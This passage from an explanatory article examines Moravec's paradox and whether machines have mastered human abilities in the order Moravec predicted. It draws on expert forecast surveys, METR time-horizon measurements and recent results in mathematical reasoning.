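# Moravec's paradox and the order in which machines master human abilities

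## What Moravec claimed, and what a reversal would mean

Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning tasks people find hard are comparatively easy for machines, while perception and movement, which people find easy, are hard for machines. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in 1988.

Moravec's observation has held up only in part. A single computer program can now prove a theorem and write a letter that a widow may well find comforting, but nobody would yet trust a robot with every staircase. The program's skill at proofs and the robot's trouble with stairs fit what Moravec wrote. The letter is harder to reconcile with it, because in 1998 he put social interaction among the last abilities that machines would reach, along with walking and hand-eye coordination. Some people conclude that the order has reversed. Whether they are right depends on which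 order they mean, and Moravec's is only one possibility.

### The observation of 1988

In his book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance" at checkers or on intelligence tests, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He based this on laboratory work, some of which he had described earlier in *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984). Researchers first connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers around 1965, when programs had just begun to play games and prove theorems nearly as well as people. They gave the robots about the simplest scene they could think of, bright cubes on a dark table. The robots needed bigger computers and longer programs than chess or calculus had, and with luck they could sometimes find a block and pick it up.

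Mobile robots did worse. The Stanford Cart, a camera on wheels controlled by a mainframe, stopped to compute for about fifteen minutes before each metre and took about five hours to cross a large room. Moravec also invented a scenario to show how a mobile robot can fail when it meets something its program did not allow for. Someone sends a robot down a hall to fetch a cup from behind the third door. The robot misses the second door, which is badly lit and has garish posters on it, so it mistakes the fourth door for the third and heads into a stairwell.

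By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, as long as somebody typed in the moves. But Moravec (1991) wrote in *The Universal Robot* that the best robotics could offer for finding and moving the pieces on an ordinary board was a complex and unreliable machine.

Others had come to much the same view. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had spent years with his colleague Seymour Papert on a robot that built towers from children's blocks. Minsky (1986), in *Easy Things Are Hard*, recalled how much trouble even simple rules caused, such as not reusing a block that is already part of the tower, and concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist also at MIT, complained that his field had equated intelligence with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging",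 and set out to build robots that sensed and acted without any reasoning. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the lesson as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He forecast that machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts and parole board members long before those of gardeners, cooks and receptionists. A receptionist's job, unlike a gardener's or a cook's, is mostly talk, but Pinker had little reason to separate talk from gardening in 1994 because machines could do neither.

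In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) gives a milder version of the paradox, which holds only that a task's difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for machines, not that the order is reversed. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Machines can now see some of what a one-year-old can, so the set of tasks that are hard for them has changed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further and objects, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), that nobody has tested the paradox empirically.

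### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec explained the pattern by the age of the abilities. Put together from the 1988 book and the 1991 essay, the argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection goes on improving a skill for as long as survival depends on it. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old.
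2. Large parts of the human brain have therefore become efficient machinery for perception and movement. The parts that people use for reasoning are poorly organized for it.
3. The old machinery works mostly below awareness, and everybody has it, so what it does feels effortless and looks commonplace. Reasoning feels hard because people are, in an absolute sense, not very good at it.
4. An engineer has to reproduce the work that the brain does, and the feeling of effort is no guide to how much work that is.
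5. Perception and movement should therefore demand far more of a machine than reasoning does.

Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. He grouped common sense with perception as a weakness of computers. He illustrated their advantage in arithmetic with the calculation of pi. In the nineteenth century, William Shanks spent several years working out 707 digits by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989, a computer being tested produced more than a billion digits in a few months.

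In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) compared conscious calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. He argued that clerical work is tiring mostly because of everything the clerk must shut out, from the smell of the ink to worries about the family. In passing, he also added to his earlier argument a layer of social instincts, which lie under the ripples and arose over several million years. Under those lie the mechanisms of perception and movement, which are hundreds of millions of years old. On this account, social ability is far older than bookkeeping and far younger than walking. These dates bear on what Moravec should have predicted, whether or not age is what makes a skill hard to build.

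### The landscape of 1998

The best-known statement of the order is the "landscape of human competence" that Moravec (1998) described in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The higher the ground, the better people are at the abilities located there. Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the high peaks. Everybody lives on the peaks, and it takes great effort to reach the rest. Growing computer performance is like water slowly flooding the terrain, so machines first master what people do worst.

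In Moravec's metaphor, the water had drowned the lowlands half a century earlier, when computers began to replace human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 it had reached the foothills. A program called EQP had proved a conjecture in algebra in 1996 that had eluded mathematicians for sixty years, and IBM's chess machine Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec expected the water to cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about 2048. After that, he wrote, machines would be able to "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject". Because that date is still more than twenty years away, an ability that machines lack in 2026 is not evidence against him, though one they mastered out of order might be.

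The height of the water stood for computing power, and Moravec estimated how much would be needed to reach the peaks. The human retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A computer vision program needs about a hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS for human ability as a whole, which Moravec expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s.

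Commentators on the paper challenged the calculation at once. Anders Sandberg counted links between columns of neurons instead and got a figure a hundred times higher. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, raised a more awkward objection. Many AI researchers, he pointed out, believed their progress was limited by how much knowledge their programs contained, and if they were right, faster processors would not necessarily bring better results. Moravec answered that unconscious abilities would require "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", but he still thought computing power determined the pace of progress.

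This exchange matters more for the map than either man had reason to notice. If computing power alone determines when machines master an ability, the water is level everywhere, and machines will master two abilities at the same time if both need the same computing power. If knowledge matters too, the water can be higher in some places than in others, depending on what there is for a machine to learn from.

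### The machines in question now

The program that writes the letter is a language model, a neural network that engineers train to predict text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the word that actually followed and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more likely. After training on an enormous amount of text, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly. Developers then train it further, rewarding answers that people rate highly or that an automatic check confirms, until it can answer questions, work through problems in steps and use software to carry out tasks.

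Robot learning often uses the same kind of network, trained to output the next movement of the motors. Engineers may steer a robot through a task many times by remote control and train the network to copy them. They may also let the robot practise by trial and error, usually in a simulation, where a fall does no damage. Moravec sketched the simulation method in 1991, describing a kitchen robot that practises cooking beef Stroganoff in simulation, at first banging its elbow on a cabinet, until it can cook the dish without a collision. A newer design, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language as input and outputs movements.

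Imitating text and moving a body are different problems, even when the neural networks are similar. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) describes what a robot faces: continuous control in real time, noisy and partial sensor data, physical consequences for errors, and no chance to reset. A language model learns mostly from stored data that other people collected. A child spends months picking things up before encountering the word "heavy", while the model learns the word from the words that appear around it in text. The paper's present-day version of the paradox is that AI passes the bar exam and solves open problems in mathematics, yet cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes.

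### Three claims that the order has reversed

Someone who says that the order has reversed may be making any of these claims:

- (a) The popular expectation has failed. People thought that machines would take over manual work first and creative or caring work last, and it has gone the other way.
- (b) Moravec's own order has failed. Social interaction, one of his three peaks, went under before the other two.
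- (c) The whole order has turned over, so that reasoning is now harder for machines than movement.

Moravec's claim and its reversal are both about an order of mastery, the sequence in which machines reach a stated human standard on different abilities. The standard may be the median adult, a trained professional or the best in the world, but it has to be the same for each ability being compared. Holding a robot to the level of a professional cook and a chatbot to that of an average stranger could change the order simply because the standards differ.

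Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, expressed the popular expectation in 2014, when he told a conference that a computer doctor would crunch numbers better than a human one, but that no computer came close to people in cases requiring judgment, creativity or empathy. Jones (2023) reported in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* that he told the same conference nine years later that "Creativity has been easier for AI than people thought". To support claim (a), it is enough to show that machines could write, illustrate or console as well as an ordinary paid worker before they could clean a stranger's bathroom that well. Machines did master some manual work first, and robots were already spray-painting and spot-welding cars in 1991. But a fixed arm on an assembly line meets nearly the same conditions every time, so the fair comparison is with manual work in places the machine has not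 seen before.

Some forecasters only partly shared the popular view. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that machines could in principle take over about 47% of US jobs. They assumed, as they recall in the Oxford Martin School's *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, that people would keep the advantage in creativity, complex social interaction and unstructured environments. This is a mixture of Altman's list and Moravec's peaks. Moravec also shared only part of the popular view. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) wrote that construction, repair and cleaning would stay in human hands even if computers soon automated most informational work. If office work has been automated before cleaning, that supports his forecast. But he expected robots to manage household chores before they had any grasp of human psychology, so a machine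 that consoles people before it can clean for them counts against his forecast too.

Claim (b), the one against Moravec, needs much more evidence. Machines would have to meet a named standard in social interaction while missing the matching standard in walking and in handling objects, and the social evidence would have to cover what people actually do when they interact. A comforting letter is expressed empathy, meaning words or behaviour that a recipient or observer judges to be empathic, whatever lies behind them. Social interaction also involves noticing that somebody at the table has gone quiet, and acting next week in line with what one said today. Zador and colleagues warn that language models can produce empathic-sounding language and then not act on it. High scores on written tests would therefore show substantial progress in social interaction, but perhaps not mastery of it.

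Even then, the 1998 map could still be partly right, because Moravec named three peaks and did not rank them. Given the dates in *Ripples and Puddles*, a strict reading of the evolutionary argument even implies that machines would master social interaction after chess and before walking. A wide gap would be hard to explain, because if the water rises evenly, peaks of about the same height should not flood decades apart.

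His timetable for robots is better than the map for judging whether the order has reversed. In 1991 he expected the first generation of general-purpose robots to arrive between 2000 and 2010, able to manage stairs, handle most objects and clean bathrooms. In the 2000 essay, robots acquire psychological models of the world around them only in the third generation, well after they can do chores. A machine that can work out what a person feels but cannot clean a bathroom reverses that order.

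Claim (c) would require robots that cope with unfamiliar kitchens and staircases as well as a median adult does, while machines still fall short of that adult at proofs, exams or planning. Machines' performance on the bar exam and at the dinner table points the other way. Doubts about machine reasoning are not enough to establish the claim. The Berkman Klein Center's 2026 notice of *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes Narayanan as calling superhuman AI reasoning "a myth". Even if he is right, machines could fall well short of superhuman reasoning and still reason far better than they wash dishes.

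## How an order of difficulty can be tested

All three claims of a reversal compare dates, such as the year machines could console a stranger as well as a paid worker and the year they could clean that stranger's bathroom. Setting such a date requires a definition of mastery, which specifies the human standard to be reached, the conditions, the reliability and, for most practical purposes, the cost. Each of these choices can move the date, sometimes by more than a decade.

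### One ability, many dates

Whether machines have mastered laundry depends on the test. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded all fifty towels it was given, none of which it had handled before, and took about 25 minutes for each. If folding a towel is enough, machines mastered laundry that year. In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts at the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues set a harder test. They asked machine-learning researchers when a machine would "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", as quoted in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The Berkeley robot was too slow to pass. When the writer Scott Alexander graded the forecasts up to 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, he shortened the task to folding laundry "as well as the best humans", so a robot could satisfy the original question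 and still fail his version.

The conditions of a test matter as much as the standard. A towel is a rectangle, which makes it easier to fold than a shirt with sleeves, a fitted sheet without clear corners, or a sock that comes out of the dryer inside out. The survey question didn't specify the garments or the place. A shop employee mostly refolds clean stock on a clear table, so a robot that matched her there might be no use in a family's laundry room.

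A test of difficulty also has to account for reliability. Suppose a robot folds 95% of garments correctly and its failures are independent of one another. Its chance of folding a basket of twenty without a mistake is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To fold nine baskets out of ten without a mistake, it would have to fold about 99.5% of garments correctly. A demonstration video can be accurate and still show a robot that folds only 95% correctly.

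Cost can delay the date further. A robot that folds at a third of the employee's speed saves money only if it costs less than a third as much per hour, including the wages of anyone who has to untangle it. Grace's question about laundry did not include cost. A task counted as feasible if a leading, well-funded laboratory could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. In her questions about whole occupations, though, machines had to do the job "better and more cheaply than human workers". A task could easily count as feasible by the laundry standard years before any shop bought the machine.

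Feasibility in this sense is also hard to observe, because it depends on what a laboratory could have done. The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) therefore asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public". Outsiders can check that more easily, but it gives a later date, or none, for anything that laboratories could do but have no reason to do. The loosest definition dates the mastery of laundry to 2010. The strictest requires a robot to fold whatever it finds in a stranger's home, as fast as a person, almost without error and for less than a person's wage, and no robot did this by late 2026.

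### Narayanan's objection

Even with agreed definitions, somebody has to choose the tasks, and this is where Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox goes wrong. A proper test, Narayanan argues, would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot one against the other. Nobody has done this. Researchers who find the paradox obviously true are thinking of the tasks that interest them, and those come from only two of the four possible groups:

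| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Tic-tac-toe; judging how bright an image is | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers work on soccer because human players show that it can be done, and on web search because it is useful. Programmers solve thousands of tasks as simple as tic-tac-toe without writing papers about them. Serious researchers mostly avoid predicting share prices because they expect to fail.

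Leaving out the tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and those that are hard for both, can be enough to create the paradox. In a simple example, each task has two scores, the first for people and the second for machines, where 0 means easy and 1 means hard. If the sample has two tasks that are easy only for people, scored (0, 1), and two that are easy only for machines, scored (1, 0), the correlation between the scores is −1, because every task that is hard for one group is easy for the other. Adding two tasks that are easy for both, scored (0, 0), and two that are hard for both, scored (1, 1), raises the correlation to 0.

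If the tasks divide evenly within each pair of groups, and S tasks are equally hard for people and machines while D tasks are not, the correlation is (S − D) / (S + D). With four of each, it is 0. With twenty tasks of the first kind and four of the second, it is 16/24, or about 0.67, so tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for machines too, which is the opposite of the paradox.

That last step is a problem for both sides because no complete list of tasks exists. Nobody can say what share of a fair sample should be tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, and adding enough of them can produce almost any positive correlation. Narayanan has shown that the paradox lacks support as a law about tasks in general, but not that the true correlation is zero, and there may be no true correlation. Ege Erdil's milder version, in which human difficulty predicts little about machine difficulty,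 has the same problem, since the strength of the prediction also depends on which tasks are included.

People may also drop examples that no longer fit the paradox, and if they always do, it can't be proven wrong. They used to cite computer vision as proof of the paradox. Then, in about 2012 and 2013, neural networks became much better at recognizing objects, and as Narayanan observes, people stopped mentioning vision and went on citing robots.

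Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, had lost patience with this sort of contrast before Moravec's book appeared. *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983) lists about three dozen disputes that researchers had framed as one thing versus another. One of them, problem-solving versus recognition, closely resembles Moravec's contrast and appears three times because it kept coming back. Newell thought such issues were almost always "defined only vaguely" and seldom became clearer with time. He had complained earlier that psychologists used dichotomies as substitutes for theories.

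A narrower claim can still be tested. If someone lists abilities in a predicted order before the results are in, anybody can later compare that order with what happened. Moravec did roughly that with his 1998 landscape. Tic-tac-toe has no bearing on whether machines learned to console people before they learned to walk among them. The result will hold only for the abilities on the list, but claim (b), that machines mastered social interaction before the other peaks in the landscape, concerns only those abilities. Moravec did not, however, set a human standard for each ability.

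A list in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to this ideal. It was designed to help organizations decide which work to give to AI, and it covers 18 abilities in four groups: memory, executive control, the understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative ability. The researchers graded the demands on each ability from 0 to 5. Most adults could meet a demand at level 1, and only a small minority could meet one at level 5. The researchers then estimated the levels of six AI systems from their results on existing test questions. These levels varied more between abilities than between model families.

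Researchers could repeat such a profile every year and see which abilities reach a given level first. But Prunty and colleagues set the levels by intuition rather than by testing people, and defined them separately for each ability, so level 4 in memory and level 4 in working out what others think may not be equally rare. They also treat physical abilities as categories that do not apply to AI. Their list could therefore show whether machines mastered social understanding before spatial understanding, but not whether they mastered either before physical skills such as carrying a tray upstairs.

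### What the researchers of 2016 expected

Grace's survey, which included laundry, is the best existing material for a test because it fixed the tasks and their wording ten years ago. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Each respondent judged four tasks chosen at random from a list of 32, so the forecast for laundry comes from only 30 people and the one for the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, from 45.

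The researchers asked every question in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take until a task had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years (the fixed-years framing). The two framings are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers. When the task was writing a good history essay, the first group's median estimate for a 50% chance was seven years, or 2023. The second group's median estimate was a 25% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within twenty, or by 2036.

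The framing matters because writers quote the numbers without mentioning it. The often-repeated medians of 5.5 years for laundry, 7 for the essay and 35 for the Putnam all come from the fixed-probabilities framing. Grace and colleagues combined the answers from both framings. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The results for laundry (5.6 years) and the Putnam (33.8) are close to the fixed-probabilities medians, but the result for the essay is higher, at 9.6 years.

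The table shows both versions alongside the outcome for five of the tasks and two occupations, truck driver and surgeon. The forecasts are in years from 2016.

| Task or job | Human standard in the question | Even chance, fixed probabilities | Even chance, both framings | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Median clothing store employee, at the same speed | 5.5 | 5.6 | Not clearly met |
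| School history essay | High grades, and no plagiarism detected | 7 | 9.6 | Met in 2023 |
| Translation | Fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating | 7 | 8 | Met after early 2023 |
| Transcribing speech | Typical person, with varied accents and noise | 10 | 7.8 | Met in 2022 |
| Putnam contest | Best human entrants | 35 | 33.8 | Met by the end of 2025 |
| Truck driver | Better and cheaper than human workers | 10 | about 11 | Not met for the whole job |
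| Surgeon | Better and cheaper than human workers | 30 | about 37 | Not met |

The dates for transcription and the essay come from Alexander and two other judges. They had not yet counted translation as achieved, but later language models translate most widely spoken languages at least as well as an untrained bilingual person. The date for the essay is debatable. In 2016 a plagiarism detector was software that searched for copied passages, but schools now also use software that tries to recognize machine writing, and a judge who required the essay to pass that too would choose a later date. Driverless trucks are on public roads, as Narayanan notes, but a trucker's job also includes difficult loading bays and roads that nobody has mapped for a machine. Robots can fold clothes, but not yet as quickly and reliably as a practised shop employee.

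The human standards in the second column are badly mismatched. Grace and colleagues described their milestones as expert or professional performance, but the standards in the questions ranged from an untrained translator to the best young mathematicians in North America. The two occupations come from a separate block of questions, and respondents gave much later dates when asked about jobs. On average, they expected machines to beat people at every task in 45 years but to be able to do every job in 122 years, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. For this reason, AI Impacts warns readers not to compare a task with a similar-sounding occupation. Surgeon may come last partly because respondents were asked about it as a job.

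### How well the order held up

One way to compare the orders is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the tasks fell in the forecast order, −1 if they fell in the reverse order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Transcription ranks first by outcome, followed by the essay, translation and the Putnam, with laundry, trucks and surgery tied for last. This order has a correlation of 0.33 with the combined forecasts and 0.08 with the fixed-probabilities forecasts, so the relationship is either weak or practically absent, depending on how Grace phrased the question.

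A single item, laundry, makes an even bigger difference. Removing it raises the correlation with the combined forecasts from 0.33 to 0.84. Keeping it but accepting a robot from late 2026 as good enough raises the correlation to 0.50. None of these correlations is high enough to make chance an unlikely explanation by the usual standard, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.79 with seven items and about 0.89 with six.

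Moravec's order can be scored on the same list, but the result is just as sensitive to small changes in the ranking. If he would have put the mathematics contest first, then the three language tasks together, then the three jobs for hands and eyes, the correlation with the outcome is 0.72, far higher than the researchers achieved. But recognizing speech in a noisy room is perception, which Moravec considered hard for machines. Moving transcription into the last group, as a strict reader of *Mind Children* might well do, lowers the correlation to 0.37. Anyone who sorts the items today also knows the outcome, which may influence where they put them.

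The comparison between laundry and the Putnam survives most of these doubts. In 2016, the researchers expected machines to fold laundry about 28 years before they could win the contest. Moravec's 1988 observation would have suggested the opposite order. Machines went on to outscore the best contestants while robots had still not matched the median shop employee at folding laundry. The difference in standards can't explain this, because laundry had the lower standard. This is only one pair of tasks, but it counts against claim (c), that reasoning has become harder for machines than movement.

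The full list of 32 tasks allows a broader check, at least up to 2023. Alexander found that the experts of 2016 had predicted the dates well. They were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and only one outcome fell outside the range they were 90% sure of. This was Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. The experts had expected machines to beat the best human players within about four years, sooner than almost anything else on the list.

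But when Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, the correlation between the order the new respondents expected and the order in which machines reached the milestones was only about 0.1 to 0.2. The respondents gave 2027 as the year for winning at poker, which a program had already done in 2019. They also gave 2027 for laundry, translation, transcription and the Putnam, so their forecasts did not rank these four tasks. Alexander suspects that people who are asked such questions say about three years if a task sounds easy, five to ten if it sounds moderately hard, and fifty if it sounds very hard. In 2016 those intervals happened to match when machines reached the milestones. If he is right, the accurate dates in the first survey are weak evidence that experts know which ability machines will master next.

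Later surveys show that experts changed their minds about the order, particularly about mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that the forecast for the Putnam moved 29 years closer between 2016 and 2019, even though the 2019 question required public achievement, not just feasibility. But when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 18 of the tasks across the surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they found that the 2022 and 2023 forecasts were later than the 2016 ones for 15 of them. In the autumn of 2023, their 2,778 respondents still expected machines to do laundry within ten years.

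Judges also disagree about whether a task has been achieved. One task was to outperform professional game testers on every game for the Atari console without game-specific knowledge. Zhang and colleagues counted it as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published its Agent57 program. Alexander's judges still counted it as unachieved three years later. An order based on differences of a year or two means very little when judges can disagree by at least three years.

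The survey also lacks the evidence needed to test claim (b), because none of its 32 tasks involves comforting anybody or working out what a person feels. The closest is telephone banking, which a machine had to provide as well as human operators "without annoying customers more than humans". Machine-learning researchers helped to write the list in 2016, and it reflected their interests, as Narayanan would expect.

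### The bottlenecks of 2013

Three years earlier, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne did include social ability in their forecast for US jobs, which rested on three engineering bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They measured how much each occupation depended on these, using nine features from a US government database of jobs. They used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces to measure manipulation, and originality and knowledge of the fine arts to measure creativity. For social intelligence they used perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others.

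Frey and Osborne also expected a sequence, with transport, office work and production to be automated first. After a slowdown, a second wave would depend mainly on machines overcoming the creative and social bottlenecks. Jobs that needed deft hands would fall between the two. This order is close to the popular expectation and differs from Moravec's map, which has no peak for creativity and does not rank manual skill below social skill.

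On the evidence so far, the sequence looks wrong in the middle. Programs could write essays and letters of condolence while robots still couldn't cope with cramped spaces or odd-shaped objects. This supports claim (a), which concerns only the popular expectation. But Frey and Osborne's predictions can't be scored as strictly as the survey, because they gave no date for overcoming any bottleneck and no human standard for judging whether it had been overcome. "Originality" in their data describes how much a job calls for new ideas, and a program can write a serviceable history essay without a new idea. "Caring for others" is similarly broad, and writing a kind letter is only a small part of it.

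### Measuring how long a task machines can manage

Researchers can avoid relying on forecasts by measuring different abilities on one scale. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, uses the time a skilled person takes to do a task as its scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then fitted a curve to the results to estimate each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes on half of its attempts. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

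The curve can also be used to estimate how long a user must wait for a more reliable model. If a task takes a person time t and the model's horizon is h, the odds of success are e raised to the power β × log₂(h/t), where β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A task as long as the horizon has odds of 1, or a 50% chance of success. In METR's software tests β averages about 0.6. For an 80% chance the odds must be 4, which requires a task about a fifth as long as the horizon, and Kwa, West and colleagues did find 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons. If the same curve held up to 99%, the task would have to be about 200 times shorter than the horizon. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a user who needs 80% reliability waits about 16 months longer than one who accepts 50%, and a user who needs 99% waits about four and a half years longer. Folding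 laundry may not follow this curve, but a shop would still want a success rate above 50%.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other kinds of work, mostly by reanalysing published results. In the first half of 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

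Those screen tasks show a small version of Moravec's paradox. The team that built one of the benchmarks examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The models planned the steps well but missed the button. Inaccurate clicking is probably only part of the explanation, because models also had short horizons on a similar test that gave them the page as text. The research group Epoch AI added that models could already retrieve information in moments from texts that would take most people days to read, while the best systems completed a little over 40% of simple computer tasks that take a person about two minutes. Models have improved since then, so the gaps between domains in 2025 are better evidence about the order of difficulty than about what machines can do now.

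METR based its driving figure on data reported by Tesla drivers, and counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, with k minutes between them on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to one half at k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. The figure is a poor measure of how well machines can drive, because it covers only one company's software and drivers may switch that software on only where they trust it. METR thought that the robotaxi company Waymo, which did not publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead of Tesla.

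Some of the other human times are rough. For one set of mathematics problems, they come from a single METR researcher, who tried 28 of the problems and got 24 right. Benchmarks also favour machines, because people build them from tasks that are easy to run and score, and developers can easily train on such tasks. The figures support the modest conclusion that, on METR's scale, machines were further along in coding and mathematics than in operating a screen, by a margin too large for errors of this kind to explain. This fits Moravec's observation but does not support claim (c).

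METR (2026) measured recent models on a revised set of tasks in January and again found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. As of September 2026, the tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* were still mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also cautions that the human benchmark is closer to a new hire or remote contractor than to an employee experienced in the job, so even a model with an eight-hour horizon could not do that employee's day of work.

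Social ability is missing here as well. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that its tests hardly cover the skills they require. A time horizon may not be able to measure those skills. METR dropped the measure for questions about videos because longer videos were barely harder for the models than short ones. Similarly, it is not known whether consoling a grieving person for an hour is harder for a machine than doing so for five minutes, so consolation cannot yet be placed on the scale.

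## Abstract reasoning: strong where answers can be checked

Moravec thought reasoning was comparatively easy for machines, and in mathematics they have gone far beyond the chess and algebra programs he had in mind. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof since 1859. Yet that same autumn, the leading models could not run a small experiment or design a chart in a given style well enough to satisfy an employer. All of these tasks involve reasoning, but a proof is much easier to check than a chart or the design of an experiment.

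### Closed and open-ended tasks

A task is closed if people can agree in advance on a procedure for checking whether an attempt has succeeded. It is open-ended if judging the result takes about the same expertise as producing it, as with a legal argument or the choice of a research question.

Closed tasks can be extremely hard. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of unsolved problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, and nobody knew one that worked when Epoch AI set the problem. An ordinary computer can check a proposed grid in less than a second by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

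Narayanan uses a similar distinction to argue that reasoning was never the easy part. Moravec's examples included STRIPS, a 1970s planning program that could work out how to stack blocks. Programs like it did well where all the rules were written down, and failed easily elsewhere. Narayanan argues that open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which believers in the paradox say is hard for machines. Moravec could have accepted much of this, since he too counted common sense as a weakness of computers, but then the claim that reasoning is easy would apply only to closed tasks.

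### Why theorem proving took seventy years

The claim was premature even for closed tasks. Moravec's landscape puts theorem proving in the foothills, among the abilities machines had reached by 1998. Programs had been proving theorems since 1956, when the Logic Theorist, written by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of the logic treatise *Principia Mathematica*. But it was 2026 before machines regularly settled questions that research mathematicians cared about.

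The early programs started from a fixed set of axioms and rules and searched for a chain of steps that led to the theorem. The number of possible chains grows very quickly with the length of the proof. If ten steps are possible at each point and the proof is twenty steps long, there are 10^20 chains, and a computer that tries a billion a second would take about three thousand years to try them all. If the program can narrow the ten steps to the two most promising, only about a million chains remain, and the same computer finishes in a thousandth of a second. Programmers wrote rules of thumb to narrow the choices, and these worked best in small, tidy systems. The conjecture that the program EQP proved in 1996, for example, concerned what follows from three equations.

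Research mathematics is seldom so tidy, because a proof often depends on objects that the theorem doesn't mention. A mathematician can define a new object at any point, so the possible next steps are endless, and choosing among them takes a sense of which ideas from elsewhere might help. For example, the Riemann hypothesis concerns a single function, but the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that its proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years (reported in a digest by Torres, 2026, *No. 035*).

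Language models learned some of this judgement from the written record of what mathematicians had tried, and more of it by practising on problems whose answers a program could check. In the summer of 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. About a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath's ordinary problems.

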